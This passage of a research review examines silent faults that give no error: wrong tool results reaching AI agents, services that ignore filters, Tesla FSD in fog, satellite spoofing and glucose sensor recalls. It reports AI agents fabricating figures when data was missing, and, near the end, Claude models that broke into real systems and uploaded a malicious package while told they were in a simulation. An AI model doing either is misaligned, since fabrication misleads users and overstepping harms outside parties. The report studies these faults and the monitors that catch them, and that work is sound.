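Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ and no answer is worth 0. Withholding beats having no guard when

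$$\lambda > \frac{16.4-2.4}{74.0-1.7}\approx 0.2$$

SilentGuard is worth using if a wrong count does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct count does good. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67 percent of all tasks, and 3.3 percent of their answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90 percent, and 24.6 percent of their answers would be wrong.

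A system that repaired the count would be more useful than one that withheld it. To test this, Dip and colleagues had the harness recalculate a failed count through other queries to the same service. On the original faults, repair produced correct answers in 57.3 percent of runs and wrong ones in 3.0 percent. Withholding the count would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did over 40 times as much harm as a correct one did good.

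The researchers then wrote six new faults after freezing the method, and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a language model.

| Harness | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| Value withheld | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Withholding left 24.5 percent of answers wrong, all from faults that the count check couldn't detect. Repair left 47.2 percent wrong, and it had marked 49 of those wrong counts as verified. When part of the database timed out, repair was wrong on 34 of 36 tasks, compared with 20 when there was no guard. But when a fault skipped records with equal sort values, repair got all 36 tasks right and withholding answered none. Across the new faults, withholding was the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one did good.

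An agent can withhold a result once it detects a fault, but to repair the result it must also identify the kind of fault. This is the difference between fault detection and fault isolation. A user can act on "cannot be determined", but has no reason to doubt a wrongly repaired number that is marked as verified.

When the task was to list matching records instead of counting them, withholding on new faults reduced wrong lists from 37.8 to 11.5 percent, but it also reduced correct lists from 56.7 to 7.1 percent. The harness can test whether each returned record belongs in the list, but that test doesn't reveal records the service left out.

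### Why asking twice often fails

The simplest check is to repeat the request. Dip and colleagues had the harness send every call twice and pass only the second result to the agent. In the catalogue tasks, 74.4 percent of answers were still wrong, because a service that ignores a filter once will ignore it again. When the agent saw both results, 74.9 percent of answers were wrong, and the agent may even have taken the matching numbers as confirmation.

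Repeating a call works well when the fault is temporary. In some tasks on ToolMaze, a public set of multi-step tool tasks, a tool returns a false result only on the first call. Sending every call twice raised success on those tasks from 39.9 to 60.4 percent. SilentGuard, which repeats a call only after a check has failed, reached 47.6 percent. When the fault affected every call, sending every call twice raised success only from 25.6 to 27.0 percent. This method also repeated actions such as bookings, payments and messages more than twice per run on average.

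A check that rejects bad results can still do little good if the agent has nothing to use in their place. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on questions that required several searches. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 22.3 with none, and 4.7 with misleading ones. The researchers then added a check that accepted a result only if repeated queries returned similar text. When most results were misleading, the check rejected nearly all the bad ones, but the model then had to answer from memory, so its score improved only modestly.

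The same check made Llama-3.1-8B worse. That model scored only 2.9 without search results, so it had almost no stored knowledge to use instead. The models are old, and newer ones store more facts, but that helps only with facts they could have learned in training.

### Prompts, labels and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to check its results. Yang and colleagues instructed six models to make further tool calls when a result conflicted with their internal knowledge. With this instruction, the share of answers that used false search results fell from 75.4 to 70.0 percent. The share fell from 39.0 to 35.2 percent for false summaries and from 40.2 to 30.4 percent for false calculations. Accuracy didn't fall when the tool results were correct.

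Kraishan added one line asking the agents to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The agents noticed 59.6 percent of plausible wrong values with the line and 60.6 percent without it.

Yang and colleagues told the model to gather more evidence, while Kraishan told it to recheck the evidence it already had. The studies' tasks and measures also differed, as they did in the comparison of reasoning models. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction has less effect when the agent is carrying out a plan. The test also covered only two models from one family, and with about 96 corrupted trials per condition, it could have missed a gain of five or ten percentage points.

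An instruction to be honest has the same limit. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. When the system refused access to a file, fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, fabrication went from 38 to 40 percent. The agents in those runs mostly hadn't detected that anything was missing, so they couldn't report it.

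Requiring agents to reconsider their answers worked better in mathematics. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi intercepted each agent's first answer and made the agent review its reasoning and tool use before answering again. Both Claude models then solved every problem that had a corrupted result, up from 72.4 and 81.5 percent. In another setup, the agents could instead choose to consult a reviewer, a fresh copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed result. They did so in 7 of 54 trials, and accuracy stayed near 80 percent.

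The perfect score probably overstates what reflection can do. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and each fault affected only one call. In 11 of the 55 trials with compulsory reflection, the agent just repeated the call and received the correct value.

Reliability labels had a small effect. Yang and colleagues attached them to false search results and told the models to consider the labels. The models used the false answer in 70.3 percent of runs when the label was "Low", 74.9 percent when it was "High" and 75.4 percent with no label. Someone also has to know that a source is unreliable before labeling it "Low", which is usually the hard part.

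Training didn't solve the problem either. The most consistent method rewarded models for preferring answers that didn't use a false result over answers that did. Its largest improvement was a drop from 83.1 to 78.4 percent, which came with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy when results were correct. Some other methods made models more likely to accept false results.

Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models just after a calculation tool had returned a number. The classifiers separated correct from corrupted results almost perfectly, which suggests that the models have usable information that they don't act on. Adjusting that activity to make the models less likely to accept the tool's output had mixed results. A harness might still use such a classifier as an alarm, though the alarm would probably work only for values that the model can estimate itself,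 as in arithmetic.

### Rules learned from normal results

Most tools don't have a check as exact as the count identity. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) had a program learn rules from runs without faults. A rule might be that a price is positive, that a reply repeats the requested ID, or that one field is a fixed multiple of another. If a result breaks a rule, the harness still passes it on, but adds a warning and a list of other tools that could do the same step.

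On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the warnings raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. Panthi and Abdelfattah then removed parts of the warning to find out which mattered. The warning had no measurable effect without the list of tools, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Details of what had gone wrong made no detectable difference, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

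Warnings worked in ToolMaze and mostly failed in the catalogue partly because ToolMaze often has a second tool that can do the job, whereas the catalogue agents had no other source for the count. Naming other tools reduced the catalogue agents' wrong answers from 70.1 percent with a plain warning to 37.2 percent. But the agents mostly switched to saying that the count couldn't be determined, and correct answers fell as well.

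Learned rules catch only what they describe. To test this, Panthi and Abdelfattah used faults based on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the monitor's types of rule. Detection fell to about 46 percent. The monitor caught 83 percent of the faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 22 percent of those inside plausible text. Dip and colleagues found that the rules gave a warning in 3.5 percent of runs with wrong catalogue counts and 6.2 percent of normal runs, because a count of 250 looks as normal as a count of 60.

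Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checked an AI agent's answer as well as its progress. After any error, a stronger language model watched the agent and could send it corrections. Before the agent gave its final answer, ordinary code checked whether the answer's numbers appeared in any tool result, and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had received. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. Some of this gain may come simply from the stronger model's help.

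The monitor was least effective against partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It started monitoring only after an error, and a shortened result doesn't cause one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The recalculation couldn't help either, because it used the same incomplete rows.

### Rejecting good results

A check can also make agents reject correct results. In the mathematics study, compulsory reflection led each model to reject one valid tool result in 31 fault-free trials, a rate of 3.2 percent. Neither mistake changed a final answer. With only two cases in 62 trials, the true rate could be from under 1 percent to about 11 percent.

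Checks that rely on a model's judgment have done worse. In an early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, a language model judged whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. In the later version, the model judged only whether the agent had answered a different question, and code checked the numbers. An agent whose answer was rejected could also revise it once or submit it again, so a mistaken rejection did less harm.

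General scepticism can also make models less accurate when their inputs are correct. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare results with their own knowledge, the models used fewer false search results and summaries than when told to verify, but their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2 to 90.9 percent.

Warnings that let the agent continue are less disruptive than stopping it, but they aren't harmless. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, Panthi and Abdelfattah's agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, but five tasks were completed only with it and five only without it. Their rules produced 16 false warnings.

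The count check's advantage is that it gave no false alarms in the fault-free catalogue tests or on 49 correct answers from real services. Dip and colleagues therefore let the harness withhold a value only when an exact check failed. When a learned rule failed, the harness only warned the agent.

### A separate second source

SilentGuard sends all its queries to the service it is checking, so it isn't an independent channel. Dip and colleagues tested this limit with a simulated service that inflated every filtered count and adjusted its other replies so that the numbers still added up. The full check caught 2.8 percent of the wrong counts. The researchers concluded that only an independent source could expose such a service.

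*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a cross-check for important claims. If an agent reports that a share closed at $150, the system looks up the price with a separate financial service. If that service gives $148.50, the system flags the difference. This and similar checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds.

The example also shows why a second source is harder to use as a check than a sum. A 1 percent difference between two prices could come from an error, a different exchange or a price taken a few minutes later, so the designer has to choose a threshold. Two scientific databases can correctly return different counts because they hold different records. Two financial services may buy their prices from the same supplier, in which case they are not independent.

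None of the experiments on agents described here routinely compared a tool's result with one from a separate service and measured how many faults this caught. In one of those that came close, the ToolMaze agents switched to another listed tool after 48.6 percent of the warnings, but only as a replacement after the monitor had found a problem. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers likewise treated their second receiver as a backup.

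In a better example, from the mathematics study, agents could check an answer with a different operation, such as substituting a proposed solution back into the equation, which a fault in the equation solver wouldn't affect. Agents used this check in 19 of 55 trials with a corrupted result, and 18 of those ended correctly. But they chose when to use it, perhaps when the error was already easy to see, so these trials don't show how well it would work if it ran every time. In the other 36 trials, the agents had a second source and didn't use it, like the crew of Birgenair 301 with their standby airspeed indicator.

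### Making the service refuse

A service could prevent many of these faults by returning an error when it receives a parameter it doesn't support. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial services, uses the term "silent drop" for when a service discards a filter and returns a plausible but larger set of results. It reports that such failures are fixable and can be predicted from a service's published documents before anyone calls the service.

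Dip and colleagues tested the effect of refusing invalid requests, using nine real scientific databases. When they gave agents documentation with one filter name wrong and no guard, 89.8 percent of answers were wrong. They then had the harness check each request against the service's published parameter list and return an error for any name not on it. Wrong answers fell to 21.0 percent, and correct ones rose from 3.5 to 70.8 percent. The full SilentGuard system did no better than this check.

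This worked out much better than withholding, because the agents recovered. The error identified a problem they could fix, and most of them rewrote the query. The parameter check reported a fault that would otherwise have gone unreported, and agents handle reported faults far better.

A service that made this check itself would protect every user, including those with no harness. Stricter services might break existing programs that have sent stray parameters for years, but those programs may have been receiving wrong results. Dip and colleagues also recommend that a service report when it has returned fewer records than the user asked for.

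Refusing unknown parameter names doesn't catch a valid name with a bad value. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a wildlife database, gave the wrong date format, the service ignored the date, and every answer was still wrong with the parameter check in place. SilentGuard can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. This cut wrong answers to 20.0 percent, but only 2.9 percent were correct. Checking parameter names also doesn't help with databases that take all their conditions as one line of text. If an agent leaves out a condition because the service has no filter for it, the request contains nothing for the service to refuse. *SilentProbe* calls this a "semantic downgrade".

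The same approach works for actions that change something. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) compared ways for an agent to specify a file edit. If the agent gives a line number and the file has since shifted by one line, the edit goes in the wrong place without an error, and this corrupted 99.1 percent of files. If the agent instead quotes the text to replace, the program can refuse the edit when it doesn't find that text. A program that located the text and verified it before editing made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, although it refused some edits.

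## Silent faults in systems already in use

Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public services, mostly scientific databases, because experiments with planted faults can't show how often real services return false results. They asked each service for a count using the correct filter name, then repeated the request with two or three plausible wrong names.

### Services that ignore part of a request

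Ten of the 15 services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered query, with no error. These are four of them:

| Service | Correct count | Count returned | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 4,225 | 2,921,148 | 691 |
| NCBI gene (genes) | 1,567 | 37,885 | 24 |
| GBIF (species records) | 11,681 | 31,660 | 2.7 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 11,212 | 18,185 | 1.6 |

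An agent might notice that 2.9 million is too many, but nothing about 18,185 looks wrong.

Some services also failed silently in other ways. Three of the 14 that Dip and colleagues could test ignored a filter with a typo in its value, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 returned fewer records than requested and did not report it. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

This survey shows how services respond to mistakes, but not how often agents make them. With correct documentation and no guard, the seven open models got 92.1 percent of the counts right. The risk in practice therefore depends on how often documentation is wrong or outdated and how often agents guess.

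*SilentProbe* suggests that agents often have to guess which values a service allows. The service's published description can list them in a form that a program can check, or explain them in a sentence for human readers. Among 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions, only 15.2 percent had any rule that a program could check.

In one commercial database of people, a search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people when the job level was written as "vp" and none when it was written as "vice_president". When the size range was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the size limit and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search without one.

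The researchers then sent altered requests to services from 27 companies. All 111 requests that broke a rule a program could check produced errors. Of the 61 requests that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently. However, 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checked requests before passing them on, and the researchers are affiliated with Monid. The result is good evidence that automatic checking works, but it provides little evidence of how well the services themselves check requests.

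Twelve models also used some of these services to answer ordinary questions. In 94 runs, a wrong value left the model with an empty result. It tried another value in 11 of those runs and never found a correct one. In 41 percent of the 94, it reported to the user that no matching records existed, and in 12 percent it made up a figure. When the researchers added the list of allowed values for one parameter to a service's description, failures on that parameter fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

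### Eight weeks of one agent system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's phone. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

In one incident, a text-encoding fault made several requests fail, and a script saved the error messages in place of summaries of the owner's notes. A language model then read the messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", though there was no such crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The original error was obvious, but it reached the owner as a plausible report.

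In the 60-day incident, backups failed because the operating system denied them access to a disk. The tools Wu used to investigate were under the same restriction, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. Like the air traffic controller's altitude readings in the Aeroperú accident, the tools' output was affected by the fault it was supposed to help find.

The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks, but a person reading the output discovered about 70 percent of the incidents. The tests caught almost none, partly because Wu counted only faults that had got past them. For months, 67 of the checks had run no code and reported a pass every time. Wu found them after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check failed to report.

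Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, while those added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. The incidents all come from one system, and its designer classified them with help from an AI model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the record tracks faults over weeks, which short experiments can't do.

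### Driver assistance in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. In 2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely only on cameras. It also added a program to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images and to warn the driver. Because no other kind of sensor covers the road ahead, the program has to use the images themselves to judge whether they are degraded.

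The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has identified nine crashes in poor visibility with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In some of them, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The part of the software that plans the car's path cannot distinguish a missed vehicle from an empty road.

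Tesla started work on an update to the detection program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, so it probably would not have helped in the other six.

Nine crashes are too few to show how often the detection program fails, and NHTSA gives no figure for the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step usually precedes a recall.

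### The argument against a second sensor

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that adding radar or lidar makes a car less safe. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the car has to use one or the other, and a wrong choice can cause a crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Musk wrote that Tesla turned radar off because it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio.

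This argument is serious because a car can't simply switch off when its two channels disagree, as MCAS does. Older car radars measured height poorly, so they could mistake a bridge or an overhead sign for an obstacle in the lane. A car that braked for every apparent obstacle on the radar would sometimes brake hard for nothing, with traffic close behind. An extra sensor also adds its own faults, such as the lidar noise that led to many safety violations in tests of Baidu's Apollo.

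A simple calculation shows when the signal-to-noise argument holds. Suppose a car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead as a weighted average of a camera estimate and a radar estimate. If their errors are random and independent, with typical sizes $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, and the camera has weight $w$, the typical error of the average is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{w^2\sigma_c^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_r^2}$$

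Suppose the radar's typical error is 6 metres in any weather, and the camera's is 2 metres in clear air and 20 metres in fog. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Conditions | Camera alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 2.0 m | 3.2 m | 1.9 m |
| Fog | 20.0 m | 10.4 m | 5.7 m |

In clear air, giving this radar equal weight makes the estimate worse, as Musk says, and even the best weights barely improve it. In fog, the radar halves the error with equal weights and reduces it by more than two-thirds with the best ones. But to choose the best weights, the system has to detect that the camera has become unreliable, which Tesla's detection program often failed to do in time. A growing disagreement between the camera and the radar would be one way to detect this.

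The formula covers small random errors, but not a camera that misses another vehicle completely. Averaging the sensor readings is useless then, and the car needs a rule for what to do when one sensor detects an obstacle and the other doesn't. It could slow down and alert the driver without deciding which sensor is right. However, it would sometimes slow down unnecessarily, which can be dangerous on a fast road.

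Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras, lidar and radar. *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026) describes an August 2025 talk in which Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, showed two recordings. In both, lidar detected a pedestrian about to step into the road before the cameras registered any threat, and the vehicle avoided the pedestrian. Two clips chosen by the company can show that lidar sometimes detects a danger first, but not how often it does or how often it raises a false alarm. Thirumalai said that a proper judgement needed safety comparisons at scale.

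Tesla's public evidence is its claim that FSD is much safer than human drivers. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind this claim "weak and misleading". Even a sound comparison with human drivers would not show whether the same car would be safer with radar.

Tesla may have better evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the company's poor-visibility tests from before and after it dropped radar, and for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla had until 23 September to answer both requests.

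Musk may also object more to the radars available at the time than to radar in general. In *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) relays a report of private messages in which he admitted that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar existed. The account is second-hand, but it fits the calculation, in which a more precise radar would help even in clear air.

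Camera-only cars have false alarms too. In its letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The ambiguity argument is convincing against a poor radar or a crude average, but much weaker against using a second sensor to detect when the cameras can't see.

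### False satellite positions in airliners

Airliners get their position partly from satellite signals, and interference with those signals can be obvious or silent. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a counterfeit, so a working receiver calculates a false position. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers spoofing the greater risk because it is harder to detect and can affect several systems.

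AIN's *EASA Updates GNSS Interference Advice* (2023) lists the clock, fuel calculations, flight management computer, wind display and terrain warnings among the systems that interference can disrupt. Many terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position near a mountain can trigger a warning to pull up when the aircraft is in open sky.

The captain of Aeroperú 603 disbelieved a correct terrain warning. EASA reports that other pilots have obeyed false terrain warnings and climbed abruptly. A pilot who has seen several false warnings may ignore a real one. Near the ground, the radio altimeter can help pilots distinguish real warnings from false ones.

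EASA (2023) told airlines that crews generally got no specific alert for interference with satellite navigation. Most of the signs it listed come from comparing channels, such as a warning that the satellite position disagrees with the flight management computer's, or an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed. But some aircraft correct their inertial position with satellite fixes, so a false signal can corrupt both sides of the comparison.

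EASA revised its advice again in July 2026. The new version includes standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference (EASA, 2026), which could help prevent the kind of confusion that arose between Aeroperú 603 and its controller. The bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory.

### Glucose sensors that read too low

People with diabetes can wear a sensor on the arm that continuously reports their glucose level. In late 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving readings below the true level. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported that about 3 million sensors were affected.

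Low glucose readings are common for people with diabetes, who usually respond by eating carbohydrates or taking less insulin. If the reading is falsely low, either response raises a glucose level that is already higher than the sensor shows. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* says that by 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The agency put the recall in its most serious class. The figures cover harm reported worldwide and don't prove that the sensor caused the harm in each case.

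A finger-prick test is a good independent channel. It uses a drop of blood, a separate test strip and a meter, and takes under a minute. During an earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors that read too high, the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring CGM Sensor Recall* told patients to do this test if their symptoms didn't match the reading or they suspected the reading was wrong. That fault didn't affect the meter built into Abbott's handheld reader.

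It is hard to know when to check a glucose sensor with a finger prick. The sensors are popular because they spare people routine finger pricks, so most readings go unchecked. A patient who waits for symptoms may miss a false low, because high glucose can develop for hours before causing any. Some insulin pumps also adjust the dose automatically from a sensor's readings, and they can't check those readings against symptoms. Occasional scheduled finger pricks would catch a persistent fault that nobody suspected.

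### A false statement about the surroundings

An AI agent's instructions can also be a false input. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

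The models had other evidence about where they were, because the systems they reached were real. Anthropic found that the models discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Aeroperú 603's captain explained away correct warnings in much the same way. The testers could also have checked the statement themselves by running a program inside the test that tried to reach a public website and stopped everything if it succeeded.

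### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both in the system and in its surroundings. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't specify how many channels a system needs or require them to be independent. Three altimeters would be redundant in the ordinary sense of the word even if tape covered the static ports that feed all of them.

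The article also covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and most agents that search databases fall outside that class. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and regulators only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for them.

### Faults that nobody has noticed

Counts of silent faults in systems already in use include only the faults that somebody eventually found. Wu's record leaves out any failure that was still silent when the record ended. *SilentProbe* excluded 42 parameters because they had no visible effect on the results, although the services may have been ignoring some of them all the time. A false glucose reading enters the statistics only if someone connects an injury with the sensor.

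Operators could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of results, including ones that nobody doubts, against an independent source. If 300 randomly chosen results were all correct, the operator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all results were false. Rarer faults would need proportionally larger samples.
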